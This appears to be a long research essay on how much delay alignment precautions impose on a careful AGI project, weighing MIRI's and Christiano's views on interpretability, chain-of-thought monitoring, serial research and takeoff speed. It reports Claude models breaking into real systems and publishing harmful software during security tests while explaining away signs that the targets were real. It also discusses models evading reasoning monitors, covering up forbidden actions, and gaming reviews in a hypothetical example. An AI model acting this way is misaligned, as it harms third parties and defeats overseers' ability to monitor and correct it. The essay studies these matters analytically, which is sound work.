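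The cuts do not seem to have made the model much worse at ordinary coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A coding score for the uncut version would be stronger evidence than this comparison with other companies' models. Some users probably do lose something. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them.

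### Understanding the parts

MIRI's most demanding restriction in 2017 was that developers have a "white-boxed" understanding of their AGI. They should know which problems each part of the system is working on, how it solves them and how the parts interact. They should be able to account for all the computation that makes the system an AGI, and to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that it is safe. They should also reject any change that would make such an account impossible.

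Today's AI companies do not build systems this way. A large neural network contains billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect each other. Training adjusts them automatically, and nobody decides what each is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the weights do.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this is hard. A network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so a single neuron takes part in several different computations. Even if researchers separate the features, they can find strong connections between some that never occur together. These connections look functional but are either irrelevant to what the model does or harmful. The three Anthropic researchers studied them in a one-layer language model, vastly smaller than the models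 companies sell, because they had previously lacked a trained model of this type in which they could point to specific examples.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of full understanding. Google DeepMind's team did so first, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

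Anthropic researchers have also tried to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one AI model turns the activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction will be poor. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

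A description of what a model is thinking about is much less than the full account that MIRI wanted. A company that had insisted on MIRI's standard could not have released anything like today's language models. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a project with his standards would be much slower. It does not show whether the standard is necessary, and many prosaic alignment researchers think a developer can make a system safe without understanding every part of it.

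### Watching the system work

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a less demanding precaution. Most recent models reason step by step in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have a second AI check this text for signs of bad behavior. The developer gives up little by doing this, because the model already writes the text to get better answers.

In 2025 a group of well-known researchers published a paper whose title called this a "new and fragile opportunity". According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and asked developers to report how well they could monitor their models. Marcus (2026) recalled the paper in *Red Alert* when he warned that OpenAI was about to make its models harder to monitor.

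The opportunity has since shrunk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 27 pages to monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) observed that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Even if models are getting safer, developers will have less evidence that they are safe.

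Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in it. Models reason better without a chain of thought when their basic ability to predict text improves, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give it more control over its written reasoning, as can training on text produced by other models. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

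A careful developer could avoid an architecture that hides a model's reasoning, but it would give up some freedom of design and perhaps some performance. It would find it very hard to avoid making its models better at predicting text, since much of their progress comes from that. To keep the same level of oversight, it would have to build new monitoring tools or accept a weaker model. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, monitoring looks more like computer security than a problem that engineers solve once.

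Human approval also causes a relatively greater delay as AI improves. Yudkowsky imagined a system that can take minor actions alone but must wait for a person's approval before any major one. Before using it for something important, the programmers would talk with it at length about what it expects to happen and slow it down to inspect its thoughts.

Suppose an AI does a job in 10 days and people need 5 more days to check its decisions. A rival that skips the checks finishes in 10 days instead of 15, so the careful project takes 50% longer. If both AIs become ten times as fast, the rival finishes in 1 day and the careful project in 6, which is 500% longer, because the checks still take 5 days. Gooen's idea of concentrating the precautions would help, because the careful project could check only the most dangerous decisions, if it knew which ones they were.

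### Choosing early

The last restriction in the table accepts a short delay now to reduce the risk of a long one later. Suppose a design that is easy to align adds 6 months to a project, while the faster design has some chance of needing 3 years of extra safety work at the end. To minimize its expected delay, the project should choose the slower design whenever that chance is above one in six. In a close race, even a smaller chance might justify the 6 months if a 3-year delay would mean certain defeat.

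This calculation assumes that developers can tell which design is easy to align before they have a finished system to test. If they guess wrong, they lose the 6 months and may still face the 3 years. They would need evidence that connects decisions about architecture with how well people can later oversee the model, and the OpenAI results on monitorability are an early example.

MIRI hoped that leading researchers across the field, not just one careful project, would make this choice. A careful project would then lose nothing to its rivals, because they would be using the same kind of design. By 2022, however, Yudkowsky and Soares thought MIRI's research was producing results too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI, according to Bensinger's comments on Yudkowsky's document.

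## Why might alignment research need years that extra researchers cannot replace?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that hiring more researchers would speed up alignment enough, because they think part of the work takes years regardless of how many people do it. If they are right, a careful project could have plenty of money and still be too slow.

Work is parallel if people can do it side by side. Ten teachers can mark a pile of exam papers in about a tenth of the time one would need. People can't divide up serial work in this way, because each step depends on the one before. A medical trial that follows its patients for five years takes five years, however many doctors run it. Most large projects contain both kinds of work, and the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time they take.

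### The growth debate of 2013

In a 2013 essay on economic growth, Yudkowsky wrote that safe AI needs more insight than unsafe AI, and so more serial time. He had two problems in mind: keeping an AI's goals stable as it rewrites itself, and giving it the right goals to begin with. He also expected unsafe AI to gain more from raw computing power. Since faster growth would bring more AI researchers and faster computers, he wished for a world where the deadline fell in 2055 instead of 2035.

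Christiano objected in the comments that the argument needed five claims to be true at once. Yudkowsky answered with his own odds:

| Claim in Christiano's list | Yudkowsky's odds in favor |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5:1 to 10:1 |
| This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has begun | None, because he thought the argument did not need it |
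| The result depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | 2:1 to 4:1, together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty of that theory, compared with unsafe AI, is its serial depth | See above |
| Growth this year has a real effect on how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better |

Christiano gave each of the five claims at most an even chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. He estimated that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse. Other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would be far larger.

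Yudkowsky called this way of arguing an "unpacking fallacy". Almost anything looks improbable if a critic breaks it into enough steps. Some steps may be unnecessary, later ones become more likely once earlier ones are true, and there may be other routes to the same result. Someone could have made the moon landing look impossible this way. Christiano replied that a detailed story about the future really is unlikely. The opposite view covers many different stories, so nobody can break it into a single chain of steps.

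The estimate depends heavily on how the claims are divided. If there are five claims and each has a 50% chance of being true, multiplying those chances gives about 3%. Yudkowsky groups them into three, which at 50% each gives 12.5%. The lowest odds he gives for those three multiply to about 51%. So his grouping raises the probability fourfold, and his greater confidence in each claim raises it about fourfold again.

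The argument for a lead requires assuming much less than the argument about growth does. It depends on whether safe AI takes more serial work than unsafe AI, not on whether a richer world gets AGI sooner. The closest estimate is Yudkowsky's odds of 2:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 67% to 80%. He had no data to support these odds, but he thought the case for the opposite claim was even weaker.

Christiano found even this part strange. He compared it to saying that adding people to a dam project makes it less likely that anyone will understand the dam before it is built, because somebody will stumble on a crude way to build it. The comparison seems fair for an ordinary dam, where the builders gain nothing from finishing before they understand it, but it is less convincing when rival builders are racing and the fastest may need only a crude method.

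Christiano later became less sure that faster progress is good. In *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014), he argued that the past benefits of progress are little evidence of its effects in the very long run, since material progress must eventually stop. The following year he told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he was highly uncertain about the overall effect on existential risk.

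By 2019 Christiano thought that speeding up all AI work by 20%, safety included, "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective". Bensinger (2019), in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, reproduced the exchange and disagreed, saying he would treat faster progress across the board as bad news. In the same interview, Christiano imagined a world with twice as many AI researchers, half of whom really cared about the long term. He said this sounded like a good trade, although it would leave less time to think about alignment. Someone who believes that alignment research is limited mainly by serial time would be much more reluctant to trade years for people.

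Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) have since modeled the case for growth formally in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their model, when every sector grows faster, a civilization spends less time at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. The total risk of catastrophe can therefore fall even if the risk per year rises at first. But some safety work may not go faster with more money, however much a society is willing to spend.

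### Soares's toy model

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

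The four long pieces can run side by side, with one person on each. If *N* other people share the divisible work, and *N* is no more than 180, then:

**years needed = the larger of 25 and 900 / *N***

| People on the divisible work | Years for the divisible work | Years for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 25 | 25 |
| 180 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,800 | 5 | 25 |

Forty people can therefore finish in 25 years, with 36 on the divisible work and 4 on the rest, but even 40,000 people could not finish in 24. If AGI is 26 years away, the research is done a year early. If something brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives a year before the research is done, which Soares calls "a death sentence". AGI would still arrive first even if the same event also completed all 900 years of divisible work.

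Soares wrote this for researchers who say their work advances AI capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most of them are using up serial time to get more divisible work done, even though the divisible work was never the bottleneck. The numbers are only an illustration, and he says his real model is more complicated.

Soares thinks the work that most needs to happen one step after another is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and what they optimize for. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. It can take even longer if a field grows up around slightly wrong concepts, because only a new generation then has both the technical training to see the problem and the youth to approach it afresh. If alignment needs three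 rounds of this, Soares thinks five years would be too short however large the field became, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

He calls the other extreme "AI psychologizing". With good enough tools for looking inside an artificial mind, many people could study how it thinks, each making different observations. He places much of today's alignment research between the two extremes, and expects it to be easier to divide among researchers the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave.

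One reader pointed out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technological progress during wars suggests. Another replied that alignment is not an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. Once somebody invents a framework, many engineers could help build on it. On this view, the field needs a few people for a long time and then many for a short time, so hiring the engineers early would not finish the work much sooner.

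A 24-year-old who planned to work on alignment theory doubted that the field has to finish the theory, because a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for AI at about the human level, and that AI could help to align the next if takeoff is slow. How well the work can be divided will matter even more if AI systems take over much of the research, and *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists this among the things to consider before giving them a problem.

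### Speeding up the serial part

The toy model treats 25 years as fixed, but a serial task takes less calendar time if the person doing it gets more done each year. Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, used this point against Yudkowsky's argument about growth. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A robotic car, for example, frees the hours its owner would have spent driving. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and will get further before a newcomer has to learn the subject from the beginning.

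Suppose such conveniences let every researcher do 10% more work a year. The 25-year pieces then take a little under 23 years, so they are done before an AGI that arrives in 24. But the same growth also helps the people building unaligned AGI, and it might let them finish more than two years sooner. Grace's point shows that growth can help serial work, but not which effect is larger. It also depends on people being able to turn saved time into useful thinking, which she considered plausible but did not try to prove.

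Others have suggested helping researchers more directly. In an online discussion of how to divide theoretical work, one person proposed mowing the researchers' lawns, cooking for them and giving them experts to answer their questions. Soares guesses that good support could make a leading alignment researcher about twice as fast. In his toy model, that would cut 25 years of work to 12.5, well within the 24-year deadline, unless the 25-year figure already includes such help.

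Peer review is another way to divide work that looks serial. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that mathematicians can explore new areas fairly quickly because institutions like it let them work separately and still build on each other's results. A reviewer can find a mistake while the author works on the next step, and other mathematicians can use the published result without repeating the proof. But peer review works best after somebody has had the idea, and there may be nothing to review when progress depends on a new concept.

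Christiano's general view of research problems suggests that a 25-year chain is even less likely. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he believes that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. If the clean versions of alignment are impossible, the real problem is probably messier. It would then take more effort, but would tend to consist of many fairly easy tasks, which many people could presumably divide among themselves. If we replace the 25 years in Soares's model with ten, 94 people could finish everything in a decade.

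Christiano generalized his rule from computer science, and Soares selected his examples from the history of mathematics and physics. Neither has a systematic record of how long comparable problems took. A reader of Soares's work suggested making one by listing important discoveries and checking how much of the work on each had to happen in sequence.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In 2023 Soares gave another reason to doubt that hiring would help. He wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people does not finish in about a quarter of the time. He said that each new person with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs do not speed each other up, and Soares thought that adding John Wentworth, Adam Shimi or Vanessa Kosoy had not sped up either of them. He had tried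 several ways to get people who could lead research to work together, and failed.

He did not blame the researchers. There are many possible approaches, but few people have a promising intuition about any of them, and those who do rarely share the same one. In the extreme case, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so the field would finish 30 years after the first researcher began, no matter how many others joined later.

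This assumes that all approaches take equally long. If some fail or some are much quicker than others, trying more of them makes an early success more likely. A reader proposed treating the time to success as random. Suppose each approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given year and takes 30 years on average. With *n* independent approaches, the first success comes after 30/*n* years on average, so ten researchers working separately would need an average of three years, the same as if they had cooperated perfectly.

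That is too optimistic, because it allows a new theory to succeed on its first day. Another reader, who had simulated how the best of many bets improves as their number grows, noted that Soares's point survives if every bet needs some minimum time to pay off. Let that minimum be *m* years and keep the average at 30. Then:

**average time to the first success = *m* + (30 − *m*) / *n***

If each approach needs at least 10 years, ten researchers bring the average time down to 12 years and a hundred bring it down to 10.2. The first few extra people help a lot, but later ones add little. The gain from hiring therefore depends on how many serious approaches the field already has, and Soares named only five people.

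The lack of cooperation may also be partly a habit of this community. One alignment researcher complained that its members like to reinvent ideas and give them new names, whereas an academic journal would require them to build on earlier work. Another reader thought Soares should not expect to succeed at coordinating researchers after a few attempts, because this is a management skill and most good managers have failed many times. If they are right, alignment researchers could learn to combine their efforts, though better management would not remove any step that has to wait for a new idea.

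### Does unaligned AGI have serial steps too?

Alignment's need for many years of sequential work is a disadvantage only if unaligned AGI needs fewer. Suppose a reckless project needs 20 years of sequential work to build AGI, and alignment needs 25. A careful project that can do both kinds of work at the same time would finish only 5 years later.

One of Soares's readers asked whether he also saw building unaligned AGI as partly serial work, which extra researchers cannot speed up. If so, researchers who contribute only to the divisible part of capabilities would hardly bring AGI closer, and he would have less reason to object to their work. The reader guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs few or no further serial steps. Prosaic alignment researchers make a similar assumption when they expect roughly today's methods to lead to AGI without fundamentally new insights about intelligence. Their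 view strengthens Soares's worry, because a rival who needs no new insight can move faster by spending more money.

Extra money can also do only so much to speed up AI capabilities. A commenter in 2013 was more confident that progress in computer chips is serial than that Friendly AI research is. Chip companies already spend so much that they have probably used up the easy gains from spending more, whereas hardly anyone was paying for safety research. Companies must also wait for a training run to produce results before they can learn from them. These delays slow careful and reckless projects alike, so they give the field more time to prepare without lengthening the careful project's extra work.

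### Years before AGI and years at the end

Soares's 26-year example is about how much time the whole field has before anyone can build AGI. It includes no rival projects and no lead. If researchers finish and publish the theory by then, a careful project can use it at once, and its safety delay is only the time it needs to apply the theory to its own system.

A lead becomes important if the theory is unfinished when AGI becomes possible. The careful project then has to wait at least this long:

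**years still missing = serial years needed − serial years already done**

In the toy model, the careful project has to wait one more year if AGI becomes possible in year 24, and five more if it becomes possible in year 20. A lead could cover either wait if it also left time to use the finished AGI. Slower progress across the whole field would also help, even if no project were ahead, because researchers could complete more of the theory before the wait begins.

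Some of the serial work may be impossible to do early. A researcher who discussed interpretability with Soares gave an example from image recognition. People cannot make sense of the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the patterns that larger networks learn from photographs. Anyone who wanted to learn to interpret such patterns had to wait for the larger networks. If AGI is similar, part of the research can start only when a project has something close to AGI.

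Testing and repair at that stage could also have to happen one step after another. Suppose a project finds a flaw, retrains its system and tests it again, and each round takes three months. Four rounds take a year, even if a thousand engineers work on each one, so a rival that skips the repairs would finish a year sooner.

Soares expects "a handful of years if we're lucky" between the first rudimentary AGI and the end of the time available for alignment work. He thinks several groups will make the same discoveries, researchers will publish most of the important ideas before they learn to keep them secret, and other ideas will leak through poor computer security. He also expects some enthusiasts to convince themselves that going ahead is fine. By then, more people would want to work on alignment and they would have a real system to study, but they would still have only those few years.

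The two-year lead that Yudkowsky considered adequate would cover the year of repairs in this example, but not a missing theory that would take another ten years to develop, let alone 25. A lead that long can save a careful project only if the field has already done most of the slow conceptual work, or if the project never needed it.

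## Why did prosaic alignment researchers expect a much smaller delay?

Christiano and other prosaic alignment researchers wanted to align the machine-learning methods that companies were already using, and to do most of the research before those methods produced an AGI. A careful project would then only need time to adapt an existing alignment technique to its own system.

When Christiano set out this plan in 2016, he hoped it would work but had not shown that it would. Researchers had several promising approaches, but none was developed enough to code, and he thought finishing one might take a long and unpredictable time. If AGI had arrived the next day, careful developers would have had to hold their systems back until researchers caught up. So he agreed with MIRI that the delay would be serious if the field did not prepare.

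### The methods that everyone will use

According to *Alignment tax*, Christiano thought research could lower the tax either by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. In his 2019 talk, he gave MIRI as his example of the first approach, because it hoped for systems whose beliefs and reasoning people could read. He worked mainly on the second approach.

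This choice affects the delay because a new, more transparent kind of AI has to catch up with the ordinary kind, which large companies keep improving. If researchers learn to align ordinary neural networks instead, a careful project can use the same chips, data and training methods as its rival, and any published improvement helps both.

The work would be less useful if AGI needed quite different methods. In 2016 Christiano said only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. He still wanted it to be the largest focus of alignment research, partly because other kinds of AGI would probably share some of its techniques. Prosaic AGI was also the kind most likely to arrive soon, when the field would have had little time to prepare. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years as if it came later. He seems to have chosen well,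 since the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks.

### Research before the race

Researchers in 2016 could not know how an AGI would work in detail, but Christiano thought this mattered less than people assumed. Suppose there are three possible designs with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs completely different alignment research. People who work only on the likeliest design have an even chance of doing useful work. If somebody told them the right design in advance, their effort would be worth twice as much at most. In general:

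**largest gain from knowing the design = 1 / (probability of the likeliest design)**

He accepted that having a real AGI to experiment on might make researchers several times more efficient. But this speedup would not help a field with no idea how to proceed, and it would not remove the delay. If the research would take 12 years without AGI, and AGI makes it three times as fast, a field that waits for AGI will still need 4 years while its rivals race ahead.

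Some researchers at MIRI thought nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that no method will ever work. He also thought that if the MIRI researchers were right, the world needed to know early, because clear evidence that the problem was intractable might persuade other AI researchers to coordinate.

### Practice on weaker systems

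*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a partial response to *AGI Ruin*, answers Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but argued that they can learn something from experiments before then. Researchers can give a small model a reward that it can obtain by cheating, watch it cheat, and measure whether a proposed remedy stops the cheating.

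He also expected developers to keep training a system as it improved, rather than align a weak system and hope that the same training would hold for a vastly stronger one. Each round of training would therefore deal with an AI only somewhat more capable than the last.

Yudkowsky often compares training with natural selection, which favored humans who had many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose what to select for. He would expect breeding humans for friendliness to work across the present range of human behavior, and perhaps to break down far beyond it.

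He was more optimistic about the science than about the companies. He thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late.

He gave an example on AXRP in 2021. An AI wants only a good performance review and fakes some numbers to get one. Its developers find out a week later, so they start judging it on a whole month's results. The AI stops faking numbers because it would get caught. The developers can extend the period again whenever they find another problem, and this works each time. But the AI still wants only a good review, and one day it may be able to deceive its reviewers permanently. Until then, the developers would see a low alignment tax because each fix had taken little work.

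### A price that developers will pay

Because Christiano expected some developers to skip any costly precaution, he looked for methods cheap enough that they would adopt them without much persuasion.

Christiano expected a smaller tax partly because he counted fewer things as part of it. Shah noted in a comment on Christiano's post of the 2019 talk that the tax covers only alignment, not competence. An AI that misreads a contract or crashes a factory is a bad product even for a careless company, so a rival has to do that reliability work too. Only work that a rival would skip adds to the safety delay, and some of the work in Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets and space probes is work that a rival would also have to do.

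Christiano also set a lower standard for success. According to AI Impacts, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, whereas Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them. Those systems could then work on aligning their own successors. His project therefore has less to do before it can hand over the problem, but it has to trust the systems that take over.

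Paul Christiano's best-known method was iterated amplification. Developers first train an AI to answer questions as a person would. The person then divides harder questions among many copies of that AI and combines their answers. Developers train a second AI to do alone what the person and the copies did together, then repeat the process. Each new AI should be only a little more capable than the group that supervises it.

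Yudkowsky thought the method would be orders of magnitude too inefficient. He also doubted that it could start safely. He argued that someone of average intelligence could not produce an aligned and much cleverer person even in a thousand years, so the first AI in the chain would already have to be very intelligent, and the developers would have to align it by ordinary training. It is also unclear how many problems people can divide in this way. They can check a formal proof one line at a time, but they may have to understand a whole informal argument before judging any part of it.

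The objection about cost can be turned into a delay. Christiano told AXRP that the price of a given AI ability tends to halve in roughly a year. If a careful project has a fixed budget and has to wait until its more expensive method is affordable, then:

**delay in years = log₂(cost of the aligned system / cost of the unaligned one)**

| Cost of the aligned system | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | About 7 weeks |
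| Twice as much | 1 year |
| 10 times as much | 3.3 years |
| 100 times as much | 6.6 years |

A richer project could avoid some of the delay by paying the extra cost. Still, the two camps' cost estimates imply very different leads. A method that costs 10% more needs a lead of weeks, while one that costs 100 times more needs a longer lead than Yudkowsky ever asked for.

The best early evidence for a low alignment tax came from InstructGPT. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was more useful because OpenAI had trained it to do what people asked. For those users the tax on performance was negative, so a company had a commercial reason to do this kind of alignment work.

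OpenAI trained the model on human judgments of its answers, then tested it by having people judge its answers again. A model that optimized only for good ratings would also do well on that test, so the result does not show that alignment takes little extra work in general.

### Why the plan needs a gradual takeoff

Developers can practice on weaker systems only if those systems exist long enough. In the AXRP interview, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it takes only a month. If each round of testing and repair takes three months, developers would have time for 4 to 20 rounds under Christiano's estimate but could not finish one in a month.

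*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had. Christiano expected it to go much faster than Hanson did, but still gradually, in the sense that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

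Christiano reasoned from the pace of ordinary progress. If human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, then AIs that match those researchers are like a second team of about the same size, and the next doubling still takes between six months and a year. Later doublings come faster, but AI doesn't go from weak to unstoppable overnight. He also expected AI to be one of the world's largest industries by then. He imagined a $500 billion project at Google that everyone was watching, and thought it very unlikely that a small group would overtake it with a single clever idea.

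Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps because a fairly small biological change seems to have had enormous effects when humans evolved from other primates. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this comparison poorly. But even if progress starts gradually, it could speed up abruptly later. Someone might invent a method for AI to improve itself that at first works less well than ordinary methods but improves much faster. There would be no apparent jump on the day it caught up, but progress would be much faster from then on.

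Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in the autumn of 2021, in conversations that MIRI published. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one. It is also better evidence of how fast AI progresses than of whether it progresses in jumps, because Google DeepMind had missed gold by a single point the year before.

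A sudden jump would damage every step of Christiano's plan except the choice of methods. The project would have tested its techniques on systems that hardly resembled the new one, and much of its early research might no longer apply. A 12-month lead would leave time for three months of adaptation, but it would be too short if the project had to redo two years of research.

In his 2022 list, Christiano agreed there is a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months. He also thought that AI might seize power abruptly even if its abilities grew gradually. His case for a small delay is therefore weaker than his case that researchers can learn from experiments, because it also depends on researchers having enough time and using it well.

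### What practice may not teach

MIRI's main reply is that methods that make weak AI useful may stop working when AI becomes too capable for people to evaluate. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs molecular machinery. It might produce megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and nobody could check all their effects. If people cannot tell a good answer from a disastrous one, they cannot train an AI by rewarding the good ones.

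Christiano answered that in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with one. Developers can also train some AIs to help people check by finding convincing faults in other AIs' proposals. He did not think the problem was easy, however, because an AI that learns from human judgments will eventually learn people's mistakes as well. Most of the training methods he knew of also seemed unable to go beyond questions that people could have answered themselves with far more computing power.

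A careful project also cannot test in advance how its AI will behave once it could take over. An AI that behaves well only because it would lose a fight with its developers will pass every test before that point. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in systems too weak to profit from it. He also thought some misaligned AIs would cheat in small ways as soon as they could, instead of waiting, which would give their developers a warning.

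I find Christiano more convincing about systems whose work people can still check, alone or with help from other AIs. For systems whose work people can't check, his argument depends on methods that nobody had demonstrated when he made it. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) records Christiano's view that there was no good evidence for confident pessimism. That is fair, but a lack of evidence for pessimism does not support expecting a short delay either.

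Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic since he first argued for a lead. He now doubts that either theory or practice on weak systems will be enough, and wants humanity to pause AGI development until it has made people more intelligent. On that view, a project with a two-year lead would still fail.

### Assistants and break-ins

By 2026, AI assistants trained to follow instructions were ordinary products, as Christiano's approach would predict for systems that people can evaluate. One reader of his 2022 list went further and argued that many companies will have to solve some alignment problems before they can sell anything, because nobody would buy a system to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. A careless rival would have to solve those problems too, so they add little to the safety delay.

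In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some tests of more capable systems had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case from the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

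At first Anthropic thought the three incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, the company called the behavior misaligned. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

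Much of this fits MIRI's warning. Anthropic audited the models before release but did not find misalignment this severe, because it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

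Yet the failures were also of the mundane kind that Christiano expected to see first. The models were trying to finish their exercises, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no goals beyond the task and no cooperation between models. It could study the failures and recreate the situation as a test. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also made models less likely to explain away evidence.

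It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. Anthropic also found no single root cause, so its training may have fixed the underlying problem or only made one symptom rarer, as in Christiano's story of the performance reviews.

The improvement is also too small for a system that gets no second try. Suppose an AGI has a 70% chance of behaving well in each situation like this one, independently of the others. After four such situations, the chance that it has done no severe harm is 24%, below the 25% chance of success that Yudkowsky asks of a responsible project. Anthropic expects such harmful behavior to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and extra safeguards are running. But it concluded that safety research needs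 more time, and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable way to pace the development of frontier AI.

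## Can AI systems do the safety research quickly enough?

A project with a short lead might be able to do its safety research faster than humans could. If its AI is already good at research, the project could put thousands of copies to work on alignment and try to fit years of research into a few months.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI to do safety research in an essay that he also gave as a talk at Anthropic in April 2025. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He adapts the term from Leike. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP and then have its help with the rest of the work. He worries most about a future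 in which AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce.

The time this saves depends on how much of the research is serial. Suppose alignment would take people 30 months, and *S* of those months are serial. AI multiplies the labor on the divisible part by *k* and gets through each serial step *f* times as fast. Then:

**months needed = *S* / *f* + (30 − *S*) / *k***

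| Serial months | Labor | Speed of serial steps | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | – | 3 |
| 12 | 10 times | Unchanged | 13.8 |
| 12 | 100 times | Unchanged | 12.2 |
| 12 | 10 times | Twice as fast | 7.8 |
| 12 | 10 times | 10 times as fast | 3 |

If 12 months of the safety research must be done in sequence, a project with a 12-month lead will finish too late, however many copies of its AI it runs. Increasing the labor from 10 to 100 times the original amount saves less than two months, while doubling the speed of the sequential steps saves six.

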